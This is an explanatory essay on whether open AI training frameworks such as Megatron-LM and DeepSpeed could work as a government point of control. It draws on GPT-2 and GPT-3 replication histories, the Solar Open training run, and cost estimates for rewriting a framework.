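# Whether open training software can serve as a point of control for AI governance

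## What training software does and what makes an input controllable

Developers of large AI models train them on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips at once. To make the chips work together on a single model, they need software usually called a training framework. Two of the best known, Megatron-LM from the chip designer NVIDIA and DeepSpeed from Microsoft, are free for anyone to download. People who want governments to have a say in who builds advanced AI look for a point of control, meaning an input to AI development through which a government can decide who may build a system. Training frameworks are an odd candidate because the chips, which developers also need, are so much harder to get.

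Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a US rule in force since 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and many other countries, and to supply data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, says it is meant to stop buyers from getting round the limits on physical shipments by using chips remotely in third countries (BIS, 2026). Buyers who need no licence may still have to wait. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, reported waits of up to a year for NVIDIA systems. Developers can download training software such as Megatron-LM without waiting, and US export rules largely exempt code that its owners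 have published.

### One training run, step by step

Upstage, a South Korean company, trained a language model called Solar Open in the second half of 2025. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to train the model on 20 trillion tokens (fragments of words) over three months, using 480 NVIDIA B200 chips. The model has 102 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses 12 billion of them to process each token. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by Lablup, the company that managed the cluster, records what happened to the machines.

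Training repeats a short cycle for each batch of text. The model predicts the next token at each point in the batch, and the software measures the error. The software then computes gradients, which show how to change each parameter slightly to reduce that error. A routine called the optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the parameters.

A single chip cannot do this for a model of Solar Open's size. At two bytes each, the model's 102 billion parameters take up 204 gigabytes, but a B200 has only 192 gigabytes of memory, which must also hold gradients, the optimizer's records and intermediate results. In this run, the framework therefore divided the parameters among a group of 80 chips. Each chip held one-eightieth of them and fetched the rest layer by layer as the calculation needed them. The framework also divided the data among six such groups, which ran side by side, each with a full copy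 of the model. Every chip processed its own 28 stretches of text. Each cycle therefore covered 13,440 stretches, or about 55 million tokens, so 20 trillion tokens take about 360,000 cycles.

In every cycle the chips have to pool their gradients, or the six copies would drift apart. This exchange is much faster within a server than between servers. Each server holds eight chips, and each chip has a link inside the server that carries 1.8 terabytes a second. Between servers, all eight share a connection of 3.2 terabits (0.4 terabytes) a second. Every chip also has to wait for the slowest machine, and Lablup's operators repeatedly took servers out of the run just for being slow. When Upstage went from 16 servers to 60, throughput fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second, and the team had to change how it grouped the chips to recover the speed.

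Larger models call for further kinds of division. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) surveys frameworks that can cut up a single matrix multiplication, place successive layers on different chips, or split one long text among several chips, and that can combine these methods. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) adds a method for models built, like Solar Open, from many small sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process each token. If the experts sit on different chips, each chip has to send out roughly

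T × K × h × (EP − 1)/EP

numbers per layer. Here T is the count of tokens on the chip, K the number of experts that each token visits, h the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, and EP the number of chips that share the experts. A second exchange of the same size brings the results back. With eight chips, seven-eighths of the traffic leaves the chip but can stay inside one server. With 64, nearly all of it leaves, and on eight-chip servers most has to cross the slower network. NVIDIA puts the cost of doing this carelessly at up to 60% of total training time for a model like DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model with 685 billion parameters. Much of the engineering in a modern framework goes into keeping such traffic local or hiding it behind useful calculation.

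The framework also helps a run recover from breakdowns by regularly saving a checkpoint, which *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training performance, describes as the complete state of the run: parameters, optimizer records and the seeds of the random number generators. Solar Open's run saved one about every two hours and 13 minutes. If failures fell evenly between saves, each would lose, on average, a little over an hour's work on 480 chips, or about 530 chip-hours. Reloading took a further 31 minutes at the median. Lablup logged 17 failures in 55 days. Bigger clusters fail more often: Meta's run for Llama 3 405B, on up to 16,384 chips, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours.

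A single failed chip halts the whole training job. When this happened, Lablup's cluster manager, a separate program called Backend.AI, replaced the faulty server with one of three spares and restarted the job, and the training framework then reloaded the last checkpoint. Only four of twelve series of automatic restarts got the job running again, and manual attempts succeeded just 12.5% of the time.

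### The layers of the software

The framework is one layer in a stack, and the layers differ in how open they are. The table lists the layers used in the Solar Open run, starting with the chip.

| Layer | Job | In the Solar Open run | Usual status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip driver | Connects chip and operating system, reports faults | NVIDIA driver | Partly open |
| Programming platform and maths libraries | Run calculations on the chip | CUDA, cuDNN | Closed source, free to download |
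| Communication library | Moves data between chips | NCCL | Open |
| General machine-learning library | Defines models, computes gradients | PyTorch | Open |
| Training framework | Splits the model, saves and reloads checkpoints | TorchTitan | Open |
| Cluster manager | Assigns servers, restarts failed jobs | Backend.AI | Open and commercial products exist |
| The developer's own code and settings | Prepares data, adapts the layers below | Upstage's own | Often closed |

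Software can be free to download without being open. Anyone can download CUDA, but NVIDIA keeps most of its source code private, so outsiders cannot readily adapt it to a rival's chips. PyTorch and TorchTitan are open, so anyone can get their source code and change it freely.

Each layer also has to stay compatible with the others and with the hardware as they change. Early in the Solar Open project, parts of the software failed on the new B200 chips because Triton, an open tool for writing chip programs, did not yet support the latest CUDA. The cluster used a development build of PyTorch dated 30 August 2025, not a finished release. A developer in this position needs future updates as well as the copy it already has, and the software's authors can stop publishing updates even though nobody can recall published copies.

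### Code, insight, know-how and weights

"AI software" covers four things that spread in different ways, but people tend to treat them as one when they discuss restricting it. The mixture-of-experts design, which Solar Open shares with DeepSeek-V3, illustrates the difference.

The algorithmic insight behind a mixture-of-experts layer is very short. A small component called a router gives each expert i a score p_i(x) for each token x. The layer's output is the sum of p_i(x) × E_i(x) over the K experts with the highest scores, where E_i(x) is the output of expert i. The idea dates from the early 1990s. Someone who has read that formula can write a version for one chip without seeing anyone else's code.

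Training software implements the mixture-of-experts formula so that it can run on a large cluster. NVIDIA's open-source Megatron Core contains the routines that place experts on chips, send tokens to them, balance the load and keep memory use within limits, and developers have used it on clusters of up to thousands of chips. Rewriting these routines from the formula is possible but is a substantial engineering project.

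Practical know-how is what a team learns by running the code. When the Solar Open partners first scaled up to 60 servers, the job took more than eight hours to start. The problem had not appeared in tests on two to four servers. Staff from five organisations had to compare their records before they found that the 60 servers were requesting small, scattered pieces of data and overwhelming the storage system's index. They divided the data files among the chips and changed some storage settings, which cut the start-up time to under eight minutes. Downloading a framework would not have spared them this work. Some know-how is published, including this episode and NVIDIA's tuning procedure (find a division of the model that fits in memory, pick the fastest such division, then measure and remove bottlenecks), but a team learns much less from reading it than from doing the work.

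Model weights are a model's parameters when training ends. Anyone who has them can run the model without the training framework and without knowing how its developers trained it. Restricting training code therefore does not stop people from using open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

The standard vocabulary of AI governance does not clearly place training software in one category. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute, with human talent needed for all three. It counts source code as well as ideas under "algorithms", and includes the software that accompanies hardware under "computing power". A training framework could fit either category, so a conclusion about how controllable algorithms or compute are in general does not establish how controllable a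 framework is.

### Four properties of a controllable input

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute, the computing power used in AI, better suited to regulation than the other inputs. Nothing in their definitions limits these properties to chips.

An input is detectable if outsiders can tell who has a lot of it. The paper's example is a cluster of 20,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, which draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A building that uses this much power needs permits and a power connection, and usually shows up in satellite images. An owner might still put the machines underground, though, and finding a data centre does not reveal which models it trains.

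Excludability means that someone can keep a particular user from having the input. The owner of a chip can unplug it or end a customer's lease, and nobody else can use the chip while one customer is using it. A recipe published in a newspaper is at the other extreme, because even if the newspaper takes down the page, readers who copied the recipe can still use it and share it.

An input is quantifiable if a regulator can measure it and write the number into a rule. The November 2026 chip rule relies on this. According to Morrison Foerster, its licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered customers applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a rating that combines a chip's peak speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 rates at about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, which an inspector can count. Talent is far harder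 to measure, and Sastry and colleagues point to the weakness of measures such as citation counts.

When the supply of an input is concentrated, a government has only a few producers to monitor. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML could build. An input is also easier to control if newcomers cannot quickly fill a gap in supply. Martin reported that NVIDIA told investors in August 2026 that its sales could otherwise double the following year but would grow by only about 70% because its suppliers could not keep up. If customers with that much money cannot get more supply, a developer whom a government has cut off will struggle to do so.

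All four properties bear on whether a government could withhold an input, but not on whether developers need it. Sastry and colleagues argue separately, from the record of ever larger training runs, that frontier models need large amounts of compute. The case for using training software as a point of control also needs a separate argument about how much worse off a developer would be without it.

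### Two aims and three kinds of target

A government might restrict an input to delay the spread of a capability or to limit the number of capable developers, meaning organisations able to train a model at some stated scale. Both aims fall under what Sastry and colleagues call "allocation", which is influence over which AI systems exist, when, and who builds them. The success of a policy of delay is measured by how many months it adds before a capability that one developer has reaches others.

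The same measure can serve one aim and fail the other. Suppose a restriction added six months of engineering work for every newcomer. A laboratory with secure state funding would train the model it had planned, six months late, but a company that had reserved chips for three months, the length of the run Upstage planned, might never start.

A common rule of thumb, which NVIDIA also uses, estimates that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. For Solar Open, that gives 6 × 12 billion × 20 trillion, or about 1.4 × 10^24 operations. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) lists two higher official thresholds: 10^25 operations for extra duties under the EU's AI Act, and 10^26 for reporting under a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked.

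The leading state-backed laboratory is at the top of this range and aims at runs of 10^26 operations or more. It can pay engineers to write and maintain a framework, and the government behind it may be willing to steal software that the laboratory cannot write itself. The mid-sized company works at around 10^24 operations. Upstage, for example, has 480 chips, a framework that came bundled with PyTorch, and partners that manage its cluster and storage. Such a company benefits from a framework but has far fewer people who could write a replacement.

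A small group with rented chips may train a model with fewer than 10^23 operations, or adapt an open-weight model. If its work fits on one server, it hardly needs software for coordinating hundreds of chips. Its work can still matter for safety. Heim and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts can, took fewer than 10^23 operations, and they warn that controls on large-scale compute are poorly suited to dangerous specialised models of that size. A restriction on training frameworks could have the same problem. It might stop many developers who could otherwise train at 10^24 operations, while barely affecting the small group and delaying the state-backed laboratory by no more than the time its engineers need to write a substitute.

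## What happened when developers kept their training code private

OpenAI kept the training code for its language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) private. Other groups tried to build equivalents, and their progress is the best historical evidence of how long a developer needs to replace missing code. The evidence is imperfect because OpenAI withheld more than code and nothing prevented other companies from publishing substitutes.

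### GPT-2: about six months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, on the text of 8 million web pages. OpenAI released a technical paper, a much smaller model and code for generating text from it, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped to limit how many would do so at first. Over the following months it released larger versions in stages.

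*The Artefacts of Intelligence* (Shevlane, 2022), a doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research, describes how one interviewee, Connor Leahy, tried to reproduce GPT-2. Leahy was an undergraduate in Germany who had never worked with a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-2, or with Google's TPU chips. He estimated that the code OpenAI had released was about 80% of what he needed, since it set out the structure of the model. He had to write the parts that read the data and ran the training. The project took him about 200 hours, and Google gave him free computing worth about $43,000.

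Leahy announced in June 2019 that he had replicated GPT-2 and planned to release the result. His model was much weaker than the original. Rowan Zellers, who led a similar project, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data and probably some poor optimisation settings. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a post about the attempt, describes undocumented problems with TPUs that the author solved by trial and error. A beginner could write the missing code in a few weeks, but working code was not enough to match GPT-2. Leahy never released the model. A safety researcher persuaded him that developers should respect one another's caution, even if this model was fairly harmless.

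By then, anyone could download complete code for training a model of this kind. In late May, Zellers's team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had published Grover, a family of models that wrote fake news articles, along with models that detected such articles. The team had started only in April. It held back the largest generator's weights but posted the training code.

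Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built on that code and released a 1.5-billion-parameter model in August. Neither had worked on language models before, according to *OpenGPT-2* (2019), by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues. They changed Grover's code to match GPT-2's training objective and kept most of its settings. OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned its data, so they rebuilt the dataset from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. On standard tests of text prediction, their model generally scored between OpenAI's largest and second-largest versions.

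The students valued the computing for one training run at about $50,000. Gokaslan told Shevlane that they had actually used about $500,000 worth, all of it free from Google, to train ten models, and that the first was the best. He thought that someone willing to wait more than a month could do it for under $10,000.

The software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September. In November, OpenAI published the full GPT-2 with its code and described this as the planned last stage of the release. However, one employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

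Shevlane concludes that the policy delayed malicious users by four to seven months. Missing code can explain only part of that delay, because several organisations could train models like GPT-2 within months and chose not to release them. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard had trained a model of nearly the same size by June and kept it private. The AI companies Hugging Face and AI21 Labs deferred to OpenAI's release schedule, and NVIDIA withheld the weights of an 8.3-billion-parameter model to avoid bad publicity.

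Much of the help for outsiders came from companies that sell or rent chips. Google wanted researchers to publish work that depended on its TPUs, though the head of its free computing programme asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. Gokaslan said that training such a model at first took far more code on NVIDIA's chips than on Google's. NVIDIA closed that gap in the late summer of 2019 by publishing the code for its own large model, Megatron. Gokaslan told Shevlane that with this code and enough money, a high-school student could train a GPT-2.

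The remark was offhand and concerned a model that could generally fit on a single chip. It assumes that money will buy enough computing, and it doesn't account for the kind of mistakes that spoiled Leahy's model. Still, it shows how little protection OpenAI got from keeping its code private. NVIDIA makes its money from chips and gains customers by giving training software away, so it had no reason to hold back code as OpenAI did, even though it also held back weights.

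### GPT-3 and the software that filled the gap

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It was far too large for one chip's memory, so a developer needed software to split it across many machines. OpenAI described the model's design in a paper and sold hosted access, which let customers use GPT-3 over the internet without receiving a copy. OpenAI did not release the weights or the training software.

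NVIDIA again supplied a substitute. In April 2021, eleven months after the GPT-3 paper, its researchers and their collaborators showed how to train very large models on thousands of chips by combining several ways of dividing the work. They added the method to Megatron-LM, the framework that had grown out of the 2019 code. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier's study of nine models, traces which developers used it. The study was published by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose work includes AI governance.

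| Model | Main developer | Published | Training software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | OpenAI's own, unpublished |
| PanGu-alpha | Huawei and partners | 2021 | MindSpore |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 2021 | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 2021 | JAX, Haiku |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 2022 | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 2022 | JAX, Haiku |
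| PaLM | Google | 2022 | JAX, T5X |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 2022 | Megatron-LM |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 2022 | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed |

MindSpore is Huawei's open machine-learning software. JAX, Haiku and T5X are open tools from Google and DeepMind that are less specialised for language models than NVIDIA's Megatron-LM. NVIDIA's code appealed to professional engineers at Meta and AI21 Labs, not only to amateurs.

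EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy co-founded to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, shows how much a group with few resources could do with the free tools. Leahy told Shevlane that he could have assembled GPT-2 more or less from existing parts but could never have built GPT-3 alone. DeepSpeed did not work out of the box, though he thought five to ten good engineers could handle the problems. Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed were frustrating and time-consuming to adapt. He was still glad to have them, and called Megatron-LM "really fast".

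Hardware held EleutherAI back more. Google's free chips had been enough to train a model the size of GPT-2, but not one the size of GPT-3, and by December 2020 the volunteers were ready to give up on the larger model. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner that was moving into cloud computing, then offered them NVIDIA chips in return for testing its equipment. A global chip shortage delayed delivery. In February 2022 the group released a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

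Meta completed OPT-175B, the first successful replication of GPT-3, in May 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper, and let researchers apply for the weights. DeepMind had moved much faster. It finished training Gopher, which used more compute than GPT-3 and outperforms it, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's announcement. DeepMind did not need Megatron-LM to do this, and NVIDIA did not publish its method for models of this size until four months later.

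### How Cottier explained the delay

Cottier studied why some developers caught up much sooner than others. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text, used all its parameters for every token and took at least 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. He shortlisted language models of that size from an existing database of AI systems, asked experts for additions, and gave priority to models that resembled GPT-3, were deliberate copies of it or were heavily influenced by it. Seven of his nine cases met the definition. PanGu-alpha and GPT-NeoX-20B did not, but were informative as less successful attempts.

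Cottier relied on published papers, correspondence with experts and his own estimates. Most of the developers gave him no useful information, although people who had worked on GPT-NeoX-20B, Gopher and BLOOM did. Some of his intervals span a factor of ten, and he warns in the notes to his database that it is incomplete and that its sources are not always the most reliable.

Access to compute ranked as the largest obstacle, followed by finding people with the right machine-learning and engineering skills. Cottier estimated that compute made up 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries, with a 90% interval of 64% to 98%.

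| Cottier's estimate | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

The ranges are 90% intervals. The final run became about seven times cheaper. Better chips can account for most of that drop, because OPT-175B used NVIDIA's A100, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 chips used to train GPT-3. Cottier also credits published methods and open software with making the job technically easier, which may be one reason Meta managed with a smaller team.

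Skill and money can partly replace each other. In Cottier's model, a project's total compute bill is

B = K × Q × c × D / U

Q is the number of operations in the final run, and c is the list price per operation of renting a chip that runs at full speed. D is the fraction of the list price that the developer pays. U is utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful model arithmetic, and K allows for experiments and failed runs. For a copy of GPT-3 on rented A100s, Q × c is about $0.8 million. A top laboratory that owns its chips (D = 0.3), has U = 0.5 and spends as much on preliminary work as on the final run (K = 2) would pay about $1 million. A less experienced team with D = 0.63, U = 0.3 and K = 5 would pay about $8.6 million.

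Training software affects this bill mainly through U, and through K when bugs spoil a run. If worse software halved utilisation, both bills would double. The laboratory could easily find another million dollars, but the inexperienced team would need over $17 million and might have to abandon the project. EleutherAI reached about 0.38 utilisation with the open tools, although two people did most of the work. Google reported 0.46 or 0.58 for PaLM, depending on how it was measured. Cottier warned that utilisation does not rise linearly with experience, and was 70% confident that the model's broad implications were right.

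Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3 as the factor that had helped developers most, followed by compute paid for by sponsors and then open tools for large-scale training. Publicity mattered because the best-equipped laboratories already had the chips, engineers and data, but had not realised how much they would gain from scaling up. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. Sponsorship mattered most to groups with little money. CoreWeave paid for EleutherAI's training run, and French public research agencies gave computing time worth about €3 million to BigScience, the open collaboration that built BLOOM.

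### Diffusion cascades and the price of missing code

Cottier gives open tools more importance in another part of the study, which describes a "diffusion cascade". In this process, developers publish tools, datasets, smaller models and details of their methods, which together make it easier to reproduce a model that its owner has kept private. For example, the first version of Megatron-LM drew heavily on the design of GPT-2. NVIDIA later extended it to models of GPT-3's size, and Meta then used it to copy GPT-3. Meta also trained on part of the Pile, a text collection that EleutherAI assembled and published for its own project.

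Cottier scored the contributors to such cascades from one to five. Open training tools got five, the details that accumulate in research papers got four, and smaller open models and open datasets got three each. These scores compare only things that developers publish, so they are consistent with open training tools ranking third behind publicity and sponsored chips.

The study also distinguishes general-purpose tools from the code for a particular model. The developers in these cases published model-specific code less often than the details of their methods. GPT-3's paper gave its training settings, such as the learning rate, and EleutherAI copied them because it lacked the resources to search for its own. Cottier estimates that full disclosure of such settings saves 8% of the compute needed for a replication (90% interval 1% to 20%), and that copying them saved EleutherAI about two weeks.

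His estimates of how long GPT-3's missing training code delayed other developers are the closest the study comes to measuring software as a point of control. He thinks that if OpenAI had published the code beforehand, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B two months sooner (90% interval one to six months) and Meta would have finished OPT-175B two weeks sooner (one to six weeks). He attributes the difference to Meta's larger and more experienced staff. Most of EleutherAI's volunteers worked far less than full-time, so a paid team with the same skills would presumably have been delayed by less than two months. For the leading laboratories, which had their own private code, he was 90% confident that releasing training code a year or more after a model appeared would speed up future models by no more than a month.

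These delays are short, but the developers could use Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed instead. The delays show the effect of only one company keeping its training code private. If no substitutes had been available, EleutherAI and Meta would have had to write much more code themselves, and Cottier did not estimate how long that would have taken.

Cottier suggests that developers who want to slow a cascade should protect their specialised software, datasets and infrastructure details as well as their weights. The GPT-3 case gives this some support, since NVIDIA's researchers had to spend time working out and publishing methods that OpenAI already had. But it also shows that one developer's secrecy has a limited effect, because once NVIDIA had published its framework, everyone else could use it.

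### How much the two cases can prove

Cottier's ranking does not prove that training software hardly matters next to chips, because every developer in the cases had good software. Eight of the nine models relied on free, open tools, and OpenAI wrote its own for the ninth. Comparing these developers therefore cannot show what would happen to one without good software. The 87% figure has the same weakness, because it describes what a project spent when its framework was free. It also counts salaries but not the difficulty of finding people who can do the work, and a company without Megatron-LM would need more of those people.

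A study of finished models can show what slowed their developers down, but it also misses some of the effect because it leaves out companies that never started when the engineering looked too hard. Those companies matter most to a government that wants fewer developers able to train at GPT-3's scale. Cottier was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3, every publicly known model like it came from a company that worked on machine learning and had more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership with one. A shortage of either money or engineers could explain that pattern.

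Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 does not settle the question either. OpenAI kept its training code private both times, yet outsiders matched GPT-2 in six months, while the first deliberate copy of GPT-3 took almost two years. Shevlane attributes the difference to scale. The computing for one GPT-2 training run cost about $50,000, against $1.7 million for Meta's copy of GPT-3, even on the better chips of 2022. But the engineering also became harder, because GPT-3 no longer fitted on one chip. EleutherAI's experience comes closest to separating the effect of computing costs from that of engineering difficulty, since it had the tools but lacked the chips. Black put the chance that his EleutherAI team also had the talent to produce a full GPT-3 at 40–50%. Cottier thought this too optimistic, but still gave the team a more than 20% chance of succeeding by February 2022 if it had had enough compute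 from the start.

PanGu-alpha is just as hard to interpret. Huawei and its partners, including the government-sponsored Peng Cheng Laboratory, used their own framework to build a model with more parameters than GPT-3. They trained it with about a sixth of the computing used for GPT-3, and it performed clearly worse. Cottier gives roughly equal weight to three explanations: the team ran out of time, it ran out of money, or it hit a technical fault it could not fix. Only the last could point to a weakness in software or expertise. Even so, a state-backed Chinese project was able to train a model with about 200 billion parameters in 2021 without American frameworks.

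The ranking of the three accelerants rests on one researcher's judgement. The evidence that publicity sped up DeepMind, for instance, includes a remark by one of its researchers that GPT-3 gave the company "an organizational push". A former Google engineer told Cottier that GPT-3 was impressive as engineering but not surprising. The finding that compute was the main obstacle is much better supported, because EleutherAI's own account agrees with it and the cost estimates would have to be badly wrong to reverse it.

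More recent evidence shows that training at the scale of GPT-2 or GPT-3 has become much cheaper. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, described a program of about 4,000 lines by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that retrains the smallest GPT-2 on a single eight-chip server. OpenAI never withheld that version, which has less than a tenth of the full model's parameters. At the larger scale, Upstage planned in 2025 to train Solar Open with more than four times as many operations as GPT-3. A mid-sized company could by then plan a run that only a few laboratories could have attempted in 2020. Upstage used newer chips as well as an open framework, so it is as hard to isolate the effect of the software here as in Cottier's cases. The run also doesn't show how quickly an outsider could reproduce methods that a leading laboratory keeps private today. In 2022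 Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading developers of language models would publish less in future, which would leave later imitators with fewer details to copy than EleutherAI had.

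## What a developer would lose without open training frameworks

Cottier's cases cannot show what happens to a developer without good training software, so a rough estimate has to rely on arithmetic. If Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and similar frameworks became unavailable, a developer would pay once to write a replacement. It would also pay more for every training run if the replacement used its chips less efficiently.

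### The cost of one run

The price of a run depends heavily on utilisation, which developers calculate as follows:

utilisation = (tokens per second × operations per token) / (chips × peak speed)

The rule of six operations per parameter per token leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to others in the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, adds a term for it that grows with the length of the text. Without that term, the formula for how long a run takes is simple:

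training time = 6 × parameters × tokens / (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

The simplification causes little error for texts of moderate length. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and reports a total of 6.74 × 10^24 operations from a count of every major operation. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives 6.3 × 10^24, about 7% less.

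Suppose a hypothetical developer trains a model of that size on 2,048 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the usual figure for an NVIDIA H100. At 40% utilisation, the run takes about 90 days and 4.4 million chip-hours, which cost $8.8 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. At 20%, the time and cost double to 180 days and nearly $18 million.

Suppose also that 20 engineers, each costing $40,000 a month, could write a replacement framework in six months. The replacement would then cost $4.8 million. The table applies the same prices to a training run with as many operations as Solar Open's and to one that costs a billion dollars.

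| | Run of Solar Open's size | Illustrative run | Billion-dollar run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | 1.4 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^26 |
| Computing at 40% utilisation | $2 million | $8.8 million | $1 billion |
| Extra computing at 20% utilisation | $2 million | $8.8 million | $1 billion |
| Rewriting the framework | $4.8 million | $4.8 million | $4.8 million |
| Rewrite as a share of computing at 40% | 240% | 54% | 0.5% |

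The rewrite costs more than half as much as the illustrative run but only about 0.5% as much as the billion-dollar one, so it is a far greater burden for small developers. Poor utilisation raises every developer's computing bill in the same proportion, but large developers have more reason to fix it. Raising utilisation from 20% to 21% would save about $95 million on the billion-dollar run, enough to pay nearly 200 engineers for a year. On the illustrative run it would save about $0.8 million, less than the cost of two engineers for a year. A company with a run of Solar Open's size would lose less by using crude software than by paying for a good replacement, provided the crude software worked at all.

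Small developers could spread the expense of a replacement by sharing it or using it for several models. They might lose more from the delay than from paying the engineers. If the developer in the illustration had already rented its chips, leaving them idle during a six-month rewrite would cost about $18 million.

### How the assumptions compare with measured runs

An experienced team training a conventional model on a familiar chip can expect to reach about 40% of the chip's peak speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests, as a rule of thumb, aiming for more than 40% and looking for faults below 30%. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reported 52% for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 chips.

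*MegaScale* (2024) compares Megatron-LM with a private framework that ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, built on top of it. In training a model of GPT-3's size on 12,288 NVIDIA A100 chips, Megatron-LM reached 41.2% utilisation and ByteDance's framework 55.2%, which would cut a run of 300 billion tokens from 2.37 days to 1.75. Adding chips made both less efficient. With the batch size held constant, Megatron-LM fell from 53.0% on 256 chips to 44.7% on 1,024, because each chip had less to calculate between exchanges of data.

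Better engineering explains only part of ByteDance's lead. On 256 chips, the team gained 17.6 percentage points over Megatron-LM. Changes to the model's design and the optimizer contributed 8.6 of those points, and most of the rest came from running communication and calculation at the same time. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) later reported a wider gap, with ByteDance's new system 1.88 times as efficient as Megatron-LM when training a 352-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 1,440 chips. Engineers usually know their own software better than the baseline, so such comparisons may overstate the difference.

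Results from 2026 are mostly below 40%. *PithTrain* (2026) presents a small open framework and compares it with Megatron-LM and TorchTitan on several mixture-of-experts models. The US company Reflection also published figures for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection trained Beam with an in-house framework that its engineers developed from Megatron-LM.

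| Model | Chips | Megatron-LM | TorchTitan | Another framework | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-sized model | 12,288 A100 | 41.2% | not tested | 55.2% (MegaScale) | *MegaScale* |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 8 H200 | 42.3% | 35.5% | 40.1% (PithTrain) | *PithTrain* |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16 H200 | 31.9% | 24.8% | 33.1% (PithTrain) | *PithTrain* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32 H200 | 21.6% | 24.6% | 32.3% (PithTrain) | *PithTrain* |
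| Beam | 6,144 GB300 | not tested | not tested | 21% (Reflection's own) | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

Reflection reached only 21% with a capable team, so 20% alone does not indicate bad software. Mixture-of-experts models spend more time moving data, and the GB300's peak speed is more than twice the H100's, so any waiting wastes more computing capacity. A fairer illustration for such a model might start at 20% and fall to 10%. The bill would still double, because the increase depends only on the ratio between the two percentages.

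It is less clear that losing a framework would halve utilisation. Utilisation differs between the working frameworks in the table by anywhere from almost nothing to a factor of 1.5. The nearest evidence on new software comes from *ForgeTrain* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents wrote training software from an empty repository. On NVIDIA chips, early versions reached 47% to 90% of Megatron-LM's utilisation, and later versions exceeded it. Halving is therefore plausible for a first attempt but probably too pessimistic for a team that keeps working on its code.

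The assumption about the rewrite is just as rough. Megatron-LM has about 149,000 lines of code and DeepSpeed 167,000, but by the same count TorchTitan has 38,000 and PithTrain had 11,000 when its developers measured it. Much of Megatron-LM's code supports models, chips and options that a given developer will never use. Twenty engineers could write 11,000 lines in far less than six months. Making that code work on thousands of chips would be harder, and PithTrain's speed tests used at most 32. Its developers also had PyTorch and other teams' published methods to build on.

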